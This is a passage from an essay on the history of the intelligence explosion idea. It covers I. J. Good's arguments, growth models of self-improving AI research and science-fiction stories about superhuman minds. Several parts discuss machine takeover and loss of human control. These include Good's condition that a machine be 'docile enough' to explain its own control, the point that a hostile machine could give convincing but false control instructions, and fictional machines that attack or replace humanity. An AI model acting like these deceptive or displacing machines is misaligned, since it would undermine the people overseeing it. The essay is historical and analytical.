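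If an equation gives an infinite value for a real quantity such as population on a certain date, the only safe conclusion is that the equation will stop working by then. Growth might slow down, collapse or give way to some new process, and the earlier data fit all three, so the curve cannot show what happens afterwards. Curves that level off have the same limitation. Stent's projection described what human beings would do, and he recognised that it might not hold for anything else.

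Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes one way smarter machines could bring the old growth curve back. On his account, more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed in the 1960s and broke the loop. Artificial intelligence might restore it by letting companies spend money on machine researchers, which they can build much faster than parents can raise children. Whether runaway growth would follow depends on how much each additional machine contributes to research. If ten times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, for example, the loop may be too weak to produce it. Population figures can't settle this because they don't measure how productive machine researchers would be.

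## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1965

The idea of machine researchers building better machine researchers is older than the doomsday equation. I. J. Good, a British statistician, described it in a lecture for an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the text in June 1959. He reasoned that designing machines takes intelligence, so an intelligent enough machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. He made this argument without a growth curve to extrapolate from.

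Good (1916–2009), born Isadore Jacob Gudak, went from Cambridge into wartime code-breaking, as organism.earth's *Irving John Good* records. He was chief statistician in Alan Turing's team at Bletchley Park, Britain's secret code-breaking centre, according to a book extract on Bookmate. Turing had worked out in 1936 what a general-purpose computer could do in principle, and during the war he talked with Good and other colleagues about making machines play chess. Good later became a leading Bayesian, holding that people should assign probabilities to their beliefs and adjust them as evidence comes in. He also assigned probabilities to his forecasts about machines.

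### The lecture at IBM

Most of the lecture was about the perceptron, a machine for recognising shapes designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He connected a grid of sensors at random to a layer of artificial neurons. An experimenter then trained the machine by strengthening the neurons that led to correct answers, rather than programming it with a definition of a square. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, liked the aim but was unimpressed by the results. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about the device, and he had not properly reported his experiments. Good's list of Rosenblatt's main contributions begins with the choice of a good name, which had helped attract publicity and a $100,000 grant.

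Good also discussed machines that improve how they learn. He said that something learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience and tends to do better as a result. The method it uses to make these changes is also a procedure, so the learner can improve it too. For example, a student who corrects her algebra after a mistake is learning, and if she notices that she learns more from worked examples than from lectures and changes how she studies, she is also improving how she learns. Good suggested that a machine could reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, and so improve without a teacher.

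Near the end, Good imagined that engineers had built a machine good enough to design machines, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and had set it to work on a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

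Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, or roughly 13 to 30 years, which put it between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In its favour, he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and he pointed out that engineers can choose between designs intelligently, unlike evolution, which is blind and wasteful. The main argument against it was the huge number of neurons in the human brain.

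Good also expected the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted researchers to keep simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, hoping this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He was too pessimistic about the speed of the transition. Chess programs, automatic translation and chatbots all became useful long before any machine could outdo people at everything, so the transition has already lasted decades.

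### The paper of 1965

Good developed the argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft of the paper that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper appeared the next year on pages 31 to 88 of a yearbook of computing research, according to dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965). Only one paragraph is about the intelligence explosion, and most of the rest is about how brains store and recall meaning.

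Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He never argued for this directly. A few pages later he wrote that such machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". He seems to have meant that disease and war might destroy humanity unless it got help from something more intelligent. This was easy to believe in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, when he gave the first of the talks the paper was based on.

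In a book extract on Gizmodo, the writer James Barrat notes that people who quote the paper often leave out its opening sentence and the condition about control at the end of the argument. Barrat's book also reports that Good had changed his mind by 1998. In an autobiographical note that year, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a machine takeover.

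### From the definition to the last invention

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to be much better at physics than the best physicist and much better at poetry than the best poet. But the definition compares it with one person at a time, and a modern computer is the work of thousands of engineers who build on one another's results. A machine could outdo each engineer separately and still fall short of what they achieve together. Its owners might easily make up the difference by running many copies of it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they could.

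Good's next premise was that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in the definition. It follows that the machine is a much better designer than any person. This conclusion about design is hard to dispute, but making a better machine also involves building prototypes, waiting for factories and running tests. Greater intelligence would help to choose the right tests, but it wouldn't make a slow test finish sooner.

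From these premises, Good concluded that the machine could design even better machines. An explosion requires the machine to design something better than itself, and being a better designer than people does not by itself guarantee that. But people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a far better designer should be able to improve on it. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The chain of improvement therefore follows if we assume that a better machine is always a better designer and set aside the difference between one engineer and thousands.

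Good went further and wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. This is the weakest step, because Good's premises include nothing about how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

Good considered one reason why machines might not go on designing better machines. In a science-fiction story that he did not name, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable, so it would keep its job and the explosion would still happen.

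Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" leaves open that people could go on inventing things for enjoyment, as they still play chess against each other, but progress would no longer depend on them. Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In 1959 Good had wanted builders to give their machines the right aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to control it. This is an odd condition, because only a machine already on our side would give honest instructions. A hostile one could give instructions that sounded just as good, and people would be unable to check them. Good later suggested in *Ethical machines* (1986) that a machine might derive ethical principles by analysing human behaviour.

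Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993, just after von Neumann's remark. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. In his view, the machine Good described would no more be a tool of humanity than people are tools of rabbits. Good did raise some worries, but only in a few lines. He wrote that the human race might become redundant, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

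The paper mainly states the self-improvement claim and raises the displacement claim as a possibility. Good also hinted at the unpredictability claim when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was talking about engineering principles, though, and did not extend the point to the future of society, as Vinge later did.

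Good did not claim the idea of an intelligence explosion as his own. He found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

### Bowden's objection and the value of a megakeynes

In August 1962, B. V. Bowden, who had once sold computers for Ferranti, said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, and that producing more people, however many, would not be a substitute for it.

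Good gave no evidence for the factor of two. If the extra money bought twice as many artificial neurons, his own figures for brains leave the effect on ability unclear. In the 1959 lecture he had noted that a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a human's, which suggests that a small difference in hardware can make a huge difference in ability. But in the 1965 paper he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, which suggests that having more neurons does not guarantee the ability to design machines.

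A better answer to Bowden doesn't depend on the guess. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and that education is lost when the person dies. Once one machine has learned something, its owners can copy the result into as many others as they can afford. Good also expected computers to become about a million times as fast as the brain. Even a machine with ordinary abilities could therefore be worth building if it ran fast enough or its owners wanted enough copies.

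Good then tried to put a value on an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, roughly three years of Britain's national output at the time. Because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, Good suggested that it would be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. That is £100,000 trillion, more than 100,000 years of world output at the 1960s level.

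He compared this with what people might actually spend. Simulating every neuron of a whole man, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anybody would provide more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of Keynes's value or £100 million, and even that might be hard to get without building the machine first. The break-even chance of success is the cost divided by the value:

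£10^8 / £10^17 = 10^−9

By Good's figures, spending £100 million would be worthwhile if it had more than one chance in a billion of producing the machine. An online transcription of the paper prints his own figure as "108", probably a garbled 10^−8, or one in a hundred million, which would be ten times that threshold.

The calculation is of little practical use, because nobody can tell a project with one chance in a billion of success from one with a chance in a trillion, and with a prize this large almost any scheme would look like a bargain. Good also admitted that the value could be negative, because the machine might do enormous harm. Suppose a good outcome is worth one megakeynes and a bad one minus one megakeynes. If the chance of a bad outcome is 49 percent, a successful project is still worth 0.02 megakeynes on average, and the break-even chance of success rises to one in twenty million.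 If the chance of a bad outcome is 51 percent, the average is negative and the project isn't worth doing at any price. A small change in how safe the machine seems therefore matters more than any plausible change in its cost.

### A parallel machine that learns like a child

Good gave no design for an ultraintelligent machine, but he thought it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working simultaneously. He predicted that by 1980 large computers would run at a billion pulses per second, a speed that processors actually reached around 2000, but he did not think that speed would be enough. By the figures he had, the human cortex contains about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and a large share of them work at once, while the computers of the time did one thing after another.

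Good proposed connecting the parts by putting a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in each artificial neuron. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the closer the match, the stronger the connection. When the machine did something right, positive reinforcement would sharpen the tuning of the connections involved. Good thought it just possible that the machine would not have to be ultraparallel, because real neurons are unreliable and the brain may need many of them to do a job that a few reliable electronic parts could do.

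Good expected the machine to gain most of its knowledge from experience. Given a large enough network, suitable settings, and connections to the outside world, it would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would be like teaching a child. It would also need to handle ordinary language very well, at first so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and later so that it could teach the instructor. He thought it might also write fine prose and poetry at high speed.

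Good was right about the general design of today's leading AI systems, although nobody builds them with radios. They are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips. They learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language, and engineers train them further by reinforcement. When Good wrote the paper, most work on machine intelligence instead programmed particular skills directly, as he had said in 1959.

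The theory of the brain that fills much of the paper has had less influence. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to an assembly of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for a moment. Good modified this by dividing assemblies into smaller subassemblies, which different assemblies can share, so that one thought can lead to another when the two have parts in common. He hoped this would explain recall, which he considered more remarkable than storage. He estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime. A computer could already store that many, but finding the right one at the right moment was harder.

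Until such a machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together. The mathematician Max Newman had suggested to him in 1946 that mathematicians could use a computer as "rough paper", and Good thought that a chess player could already do so effectively. The computer would supply speed and accuracy and the player would supply imagination, although Good pointed out that much of what looks like imagination to a chess amateur is routine to a master. He also proposed shuffling the back row of pieces before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions, so that a program could not win merely by memorising an opening. Good saw the partnership mainly as a way to attract large grants for building the machine itself, but the idea clearly anticipates Vinge's later interest in intelligence amplification.

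### Testing the explosion with numbers

If the first ultraintelligent machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the redesigns take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Infinitely many redesigns fit into four years because each takes half of the time that remains. The doublings in von Foerster's equation fit into a finite time in the same way.

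Good had this kind of runaway in mind, but it depends on each redesign taking half as long as the last. That happens in the example because each machine works twice as fast as the one before and every redesign involves the same amount of work. In most fields, though, researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The table shows what happens when speed still doubles but the work grows at different rates.

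| Work in each redesign, compared with the one before | Length of the first redesigns, in years | Time for ten redesigns | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5 | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | about 7.5 years | 8 years |
| twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no finite time |
| 3 times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 227 years | no finite time |

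If the work grows faster than the designers' speed, each redesign takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. If the two grow equally fast, the result is a steady doubling every two years, much like the progress of computer chips in Good's lifetime. But a runaway can happen even if each step is harder than the last, as long as the designers' speed grows faster than the work (second row).

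The size of the improvements matters as well. Suppose the redesigns take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, but the first makes the machine 50 percent more capable, the next 25 percent, and the gain keeps halving. Infinitely many redesigns would fit into four years, but the machine would end up only about 2.4 times as capable as the original.

No real process could follow the first row for long, because the thirtieth redesign would have to take about a tenth of a second, which is too short to build anything. If constructing each new machine took at least a month, the process would settle at twelve redesigns a year. Growth would no longer be infinite but would still be very fast, since twelve doublings multiply speed by 4,096.

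Good did not say which of these cases he expected, or why. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument about this question. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 2008 that history has many examples of tools that help people make better tools, and that these bouts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that in all such cases the human brains doing the improving had stayed the same, whereas an AI could improve the thing that does the improving. Hanson's history is a good reason to doubt Good's "unquestionably", but it is weaker evidence that a runaway won't happen, because, as Yudkowsky said, none of the examples includes the step that Good's argument is about.

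Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, put a version of the loop into equations in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He assumed that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it, and that once machines can do research, somebody spends a fixed sum on them every year. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more machine researchers, who make it cheaper still. If C is the number of researchers, human and machine together, and E is the computing power that a dollar buys, then:

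(1/E) × dE/dt = aC and dC/dt = bE

where a and b are constants. Dividing one equation by the other gives dE/dC = (a/b)C, so E grows with the square of C. The number of researchers therefore also grows at a rate that depends on its own square, like von Foerster's population, and becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point" and took it as a sign that the equations would stop being valid as it approached.

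Solomonoff's model makes explicit an assumption that Good left out. Solomonoff supposed that doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of improvement, however much progress they had already made. That is close to assuming that the work never gets harder, as in the first row of the table.

### The failed forecast and AI's part in building AI

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* marks the prediction as incorrect. The period he gave in 1959 for a really useful artificial brain had ended even earlier. These failures count against Good's timing, but they don't test his prediction of an intelligence explosion, which he expected only after such a machine existed.

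A weaker form of the loop now exists. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind described in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one component of the software that trains Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up the development of its own successors slightly.

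Anthropic, another AI company, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They said they used its AI, Claude, for about 60 percent of their work and that it made them about 50 percent more productive. Most thought they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Estimates like these are risky to rely on. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of early that year had made them 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason to measure the effect instead of asking people.

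Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if the work left to people keeps shrinking. If AI does 90 percent of the work of designing the next system and people do the other 10 percent at their old pace, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if the AI's part takes no time.

Researchers disagree about what would happen if AI took over all AI research and development. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, progress would keep speeding up even on the same chips, because more efficient software would let those chips do more research. This threshold corresponds to the boundary in the table between work that grows more slowly than the designers' speed and work that grows faster. Judging from past efficiency gains, they concluded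 that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

The main objection is that AI researchers, human or machine, need computing power for their experiments, and clever ideas may not make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading AI companies for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, extra researchers could largely replace extra computing power, which would allow runaway progress on existing chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers could hardly replace computing power, and the supply of chips would limit progress. Nearly all the researchers in the data were human, so it is also uncertain how well either version would describe a company where machines do the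 research.

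## Why science-fiction editors turned away stories about superhuman minds

In 1962, the year Good began giving the talks that became his paper, Vernor Vinge was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that he thought hardware should be able to extend memory, since memory is only the retrieval of information. In the plot, experiments on chimpanzees came before the link was tried on the hero. When he described the story at length to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee. Vinge wrote the chimpanzee's story first and kept the human one, which he considered the important one, for a sequel. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, printed the chimpanzee story in March 1966. When Vinge later sent him a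 story about an amplified human, Campbell answered that nobody could write it.

### A chimpanzee with the government's memory

Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) takes place in 1984. Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee who loves adventure novels, lives in a maze of secret tunnels under Michigan. Surgeons have enabled him to speak, and a mathematician named Dunbar has linked his brain to an optical computer elsewhere in the tunnels, using a signal that passes through rock. To program this computer, the staff connected it to a computer archive of all the US government's information, and they never disconnected it. Norman discovers that he can remember anything in the archive as if he had learned it. The archive normally supplies about 10^10 bits a day, but within weeks it is supplying 10^14. By the time the general in charge investigates, Norman has copied all 10^15 bits, including the Library of Congress.

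Norman's advantage is mostly memory. Dunbar explains that the chimpanzee could not understand differential equations just by recalling a page about them. But he could get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours by picking the clearest explanations from many textbooks. Norman also becomes more intelligent as he gets better at using the archive.

Many of the files carry a warning that unauthorized use is punishable by death, so Norman runs away. He crashes a stolen light aircraft into a pond and hitches a lift to Marquette with a drunken truck driver. From scattered facts he deduces that the Soviet Union has a serious spy network there, which American intelligence has missed, and he asks two of its agents to smuggle him into Canada. Soldiers fire a gas that makes people obey any order, but Norman keeps some of his will because part of his mind is in a tunnel miles away. When he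 runs too far from his computer, his thoughts break up into missile coordinates and strings of ones and zeros, and the soldiers catch him.

Dunbar says that beyond about fifteen miles the signal's delay would upset the coordination between brain and computer. The physics is doubtful for a hard science-fiction story, because light covers fifteen miles in less than a tenth of a millisecond, while a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. But the plot needs some such limit. The general, Pederson, later admits that they caught Norman more or less by chance, and that with more time he would probably have worked out the limit and escaped.

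Dunbar wants to try the link on a person. Pederson is horrified, because a laboratory animal has just outwitted a large armed force for nearly six hours. He argues that "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we", and that choosing even a slightly unstable person could mean the death or domestication of everyone else. He intends to have the technique suppressed. Then an aide reports that Soviet scientists have wired a dog to a computer under the Urals, and that a Soviet leader plans to use the link on himself. Pederson concludes that he has to get there first, and that the world will soon be "unimaginably different".

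If the reprinted text follows the magazine's, these last pages contain all four of the claims that Vinge combined in 1993. Pederson reflects that inventions keep bringing greater changes and that this one will increase the capacity to invent. He expects people to lose control, and he can't imagine the result. He goes ahead for a reason close to von Neumann's 1955 argument that nobody can ban a dangerous technology while rivals stand to gain from it. All this takes up only a few paragraphs, though, and a frightened general does most of the talking. The runaway process would also start with a person whose intelligence has been amplified, rather than with a machine that designs machines, as in Good's version.

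### Campbell's letter

Vinge never wrote the sequel. He recalled once trying "something similar", and Campbell's rejection letter began "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The only source for the letter is Vinge, who quoted those words in a 1987 collection of his stories and again in 2001. He gave no date and did not describe the plot. According to File 770, Campbell edited *Analog* (formerly *Astounding*) from 1937 until his death in 1971. He must therefore have written the letter between 1962 and 1971. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) repeats the writer Ted Chiang's account that Campbell turned down a proposed sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", but Vinge's own wording is vaguer.

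The refusal looks more like one editor's rule than a policy of the whole field. Vinge did not mention a refusal by any other editor, and some editors printed such stories. The magazine *If* ran Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", about linking brains to computers, in March 1962. Damon Knight took Vinge's own "Grimm's Story" for a 1968 anthology. Its heroine is a misfit on a primitive planet because of what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls her "unprecedented Intelligence".

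The rule was also odd for Campbell, because he liked stories about superhumans. In *Super Men*, a study of the theme, Attebery says Campbell promoted such stories, partly because he was interested in psychic powers, and names the Canadian writer A. E. van Vogt as his most reliable supplier.

Campbell had made the same objection to van Vogt in about 1939, when van Vogt proposed *Slan*, a novel told from the point of view of a superior kind of human. Panshin, in *Man Beyond Man*, quotes a letter in which Campbell recalled the exchange some twenty-five years later, which would be about 1965, close to when he printed "Bookworm, Run!". Campbell wrote that he had told van Vogt "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint" unless you are a superman yourself, and that van Vogt had "proved me 100% wrong".

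Van Vogt had managed to write about a superhuman in *Slan* by making his hero a nine-year-old telepath on the run, who knows little about his own kind and grows up in the course of the book. The story ran in *Astounding* from September to December 1940 and was the magazine's most popular that year. Campbell made van Vogt's method a rule, which he explained to Clifford Simak, another of his writers. He said that a superhuman must pass through the ordinary human level while growing up. An author can show him at that stage and win the reader's trust, so that the reader still trusts him once he has "passed beyond our comprehension".

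Campbell thought that a writer could portray a superhuman who was still developing but not one who was fully developed, so rejecting Vinge's story was consistent with publishing *Slan*. Vinge may have made his character too advanced from the start, but nobody can check without the manuscript.

### What an author cannot write

Campbell's objection was, in effect, that an author can't show superhuman reasoning. To show how a character reaches a conclusion, an author has to write down the steps, and can only write steps that a person could think of. The character on the page is therefore only a clever person, even if the narrator calls her a genius.

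The dilemma is real, but it applies only to reasoning that the writer must both invent and put on the page. A writer who knows no chemistry can describe a character who finds a cure for cancer in one morning and wins a Nobel Prize for it, but can't show the reasoning that led her to the cure.

Classics of Science Fiction calls the objection silly, since Campbell had been publishing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison doesn't work because a writer has to think a character's thoughts to put them on the page, but doesn't have to be able to build a rocket to describe its journey.

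The essay's examples from fiction are better. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a man with an intellectual disability into a genius who learns languages and does brilliant research. In Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineers produce people who need less sleep, leaving them more time to learn and compete. Both changes are easy to imagine, and both authors show their characters from close up. But Keyes's hero only reaches the top of the existing human range, and Kress's sleepless children gain time without thinking in stranger ways. The examples show that writers can tell many stories about enhanced minds below the level that worried Campbell.

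### Ways round the problem

The easiest way round the problem is to keep the superhuman mind offstage, or at least to show it through someone else's eyes. In older stories such as Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John*, an ordinary human friend narrates. Panshin compares this kind of narrator to an adoring cocker spaniel looking up at its master. The narrator can report what the superhuman achieves without following the reasoning. The reader has to take the intelligence on trust, which is a weakness if the story is about that intelligence. Vinge told the interviewer Blaschke in 2003 that in hard science fiction you can often see where an author has kept the superhuman minds offstage so that the background stays intelligible. He did this himself in his mid-1980s novels.

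Vinge's notes on the letter list other methods, one of which is to make the superhuman a child. His example is Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, which grew out of her story "In Hiding", about a boy named Tim, one of a group of orphans whose parents worked at an atomic plant. According to Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps 10*, Shiras gave the children IQs above 150 but left out the telepathy and other powers that were usual in the genre. Campbell's magazine ran "In Hiding", and a reader called it a "Genuine Smash Hit" in a letter listed as Author Wars' *Letter (Astounding, May 1949)*.

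Another way to write such a character is to disguise him, as Campbell did in his own story "The Idealists". A superhuman pretending to be ordinary will talk like an ordinary person, so an ordinary author can write his dialogue. Vinge added that Campbell had never mentioned making the superman senile, which the television comedy *Quark* had done to good effect.

Norman combines several of these restrictions. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, he gets his plans from adventure stories, and the scientists have given him a mental block so that he never quite realizes how unusual he is. That is why he sees nothing odd about a talking chimpanzee hitchhiking. The Alexandrian's review of Vinge's stories points out that these limits let Vinge approach the incomprehensible indirectly, without portraying it.

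A writer can fake a character's superhuman speed of thought more easily than superhuman depth. If the writer works on her escape plan for four hours a day for ninety days, that takes about 1.3 million seconds. If the character comes up with the plan in one second, she seems to think more than a million times as fast as the writer, which is about the advantage Good expected computers to have over the brain. But a person could still have found every step of the plan.

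Authors can also start from the answer. Multiplying 1,009 by 1,013 on paper takes half a minute and gives 1,022,117. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, so a character who instantly names the two factors of 1,022,117 looks like a prodigy. Detective writers do the same when they choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. The trick works for puzzles, but it doesn't help with a character who is supposed to have new kinds of ideas or want things that no human has ever wanted.

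Today a novelist can give a character superhuman skill, at least in chess, by copying the moves of a computer program. But the novelist still couldn't explain many of the moves, so the reader couldn't follow the character's thinking.

### Readers, plots and forecasts

Even a superhuman author would have trouble writing about superhuman minds, because the readers would still be human. Vinge told Blaschke that he loved grand histories of interstellar empires but had come to think that such empires would arise only after the human era. He found it sad that "the present-day audience and I are not post-human".

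Campbell worried about plot as well. When he accepted Frank Herbert's *Dune* for *Analog*, he warned that if Herbert meant to use the same hero in two more books, "You've set yourself one hell of a problem." O'Reilly, discussing Herbert's work, explains that Campbell could not see how anyone could oppose a man with such immense powers, or how there could be a story if no one could. Campbell suggested changes that would weaken the hero. A character who foresees every trap is dull even if the author and the reader can follow his thoughts perfectly. Vinge's fifteen-mile limit solves the same problem by making it possible for Norman to lose.

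Campbell and van Vogt also disagreed about whether superhuman development has a final stage. Campbell wrote of one in which the superhuman passes beyond human understanding. Panshin argues that van Vogt saw superiority as relative, a rising curve with no point where understanding suddenly fails. If van Vogt was right, a story can always portray a slightly more advanced mind, and each will be only slightly harder to follow than the last.

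Vinge sided with Campbell. He thought that a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but that a dog could never extrapolate in this way. A dog would fail even with a thousand years to think, so the difference can't be only one of speed. It is less clear that a superhuman mind would be beyond people in the same way. Unlike dogs, people can write things down and check an argument that is too long for anyone to hold in their head. With enough time and a patient explanation, they might follow much that they could never have invented.

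In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted his predictions but disagreed that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. On this view, an amplified human could understand the world after amplification, but that doesn't help a novelist whose readers haven't been amplified.

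Vinge wrote that "Bookworm, Run!" and its lesson had been important to him. He had extrapolated a technology in a straightforward way and fallen "over an abyss". He concluded that extrapolation breaks down at the point in history when people create minds greater than their own, and that the best a writer can do is approach that point.

This extends Campbell's rule well beyond fiction. A novelist needs scenes, motives and conversation, while a forecaster may need only the outcome. Someone who can't predict any of a strong chess program's moves can still safely predict that it will beat them. So the fact that nobody can write a superhuman's thoughts is good evidence that nobody can predict its particular choices, but much weaker evidence that nothing about the future could be known.

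Vinge published this account in 1987, four years after he described the singularity in *Omni*, so he may have read the later idea back into the earlier experience. The general's speech supports his account because it already contains the point about outthinking something smarter, though the word "singularity" does not appear in the story.

### Campbell's self-improving machines of 1932

At 22, Campbell wrote a story about superhuman minds, the kind he later said nobody could write. The magazine *Amazing Stories* printed it that August. He took a degree in physics the same year, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr*.

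Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) opens in 2538. Thinking machines do all the work, and only about two million people are left, most of whom spend their time on games and pleasure. A few still do science alongside the machines. The machines reason slowly and are always right in the end, while people leap to conclusions without knowing how. Then an alien fleet arrives with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed.

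The machines respond by designing a better machine. In a day they build F-1, which holds all the scientific knowledge people and machines have gathered over centuries. After a conversation about hydrogen with a human scientist named Roal, F-1 burns out its own generators building F-2, which can draw energy from destroying matter. F-2 judges that repairing F-1 is "not worth it, my type is better", and dissolves it. F-2 then makes a ruler machine, and later a mind of pure energy. The machines cannot save humanity, and Roal accepts this calmly, because machines can change overnight and life needs thousands of years. F-2's last creation drives the aliens away, and its kind inherits the solar system.

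Campbell described a chain of machines designing better machines, ending with machines replacing humanity, 27 years before Good's lecture appeared in print. He also included a failure of control. The first energy mind that F-2 makes tells F-2 that beings of matter are inefficient and immediately attacks, and F-2 only just manages to destroy it. The second is kind, and Campbell doesn't explain why the two differ.

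The story makes a weaker argument than Good's, in which greater intelligence alone makes the machine a better designer. Campbell's machines improve because of a war and because Roal supplies the crucial hint. Without human intuition, F-1 might not have got past hydrogen. Good named no titles when he pointed to science fiction in 1965, but he could have been thinking of a story like this one.

F-2 narrates the story, so the young Campbell was writing from a superhuman's viewpoint. He avoided the difficulty by having F-2 report mostly battles and construction work, with hardly any reasoning, and by making it an obsolete model that describes its successors. The energy mind speaks only a few lines. In one, it tells the aliens, "My Intelligence is beyond your comprehension", and to prove it, turns their flagship inside out without damaging it. The reader learns what the mind can do but nothing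 about how it thinks, which is consistent with the advice Campbell later gave as an editor.

### Anderson and Alfvén

Vinge thought in 1962 that he might be the first person to write about a direct link between a mind and a computer. He later admitted he was wrong, and in 1993 he named Anderson's "Kings Who Die" as the earliest story he knew on the subject. Anderson set it during a war between two great powers that fight only in space, so that their soldiers die but the Earth is spared. An American officer is captured and learns that the enemy can join a human brain to a computer. The link matters mainly as a military advantage, as it does to General Pederson, and Anderson gives at least as much attention to why people need wars. He also avoids narrating an amplified mind at length, because the prisoner discovers the link from outside.

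The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. It has hardly any characters. A historian in the far future, who may or may not be human, recounts the rise of computers and treats all of human evolution as preparation for them. People first use computers for routine work and communication, then hand over government to them because modern society has become too complicated for human brains to run. When the system breaks down, most of the population dies because people can no longer live without it. The survivors rebuild it so that computers can maintain and reproduce themselves, and the historian considers whether people are still needed.

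Alfvén's story mainly illustrates the displacement claim. His computers take over one office at a time because they are useful, without a sudden explosion or a war. The story also avoids Campbell's objection because it is written as a history, which can record what the computers decided without reproducing their deliberations. A few years later, Stanislaw Lem tried something harder and had a superhuman machine lecture in its own voice.

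## Stanislaw Lem on machines that surpass their makers, 1964 to 1981

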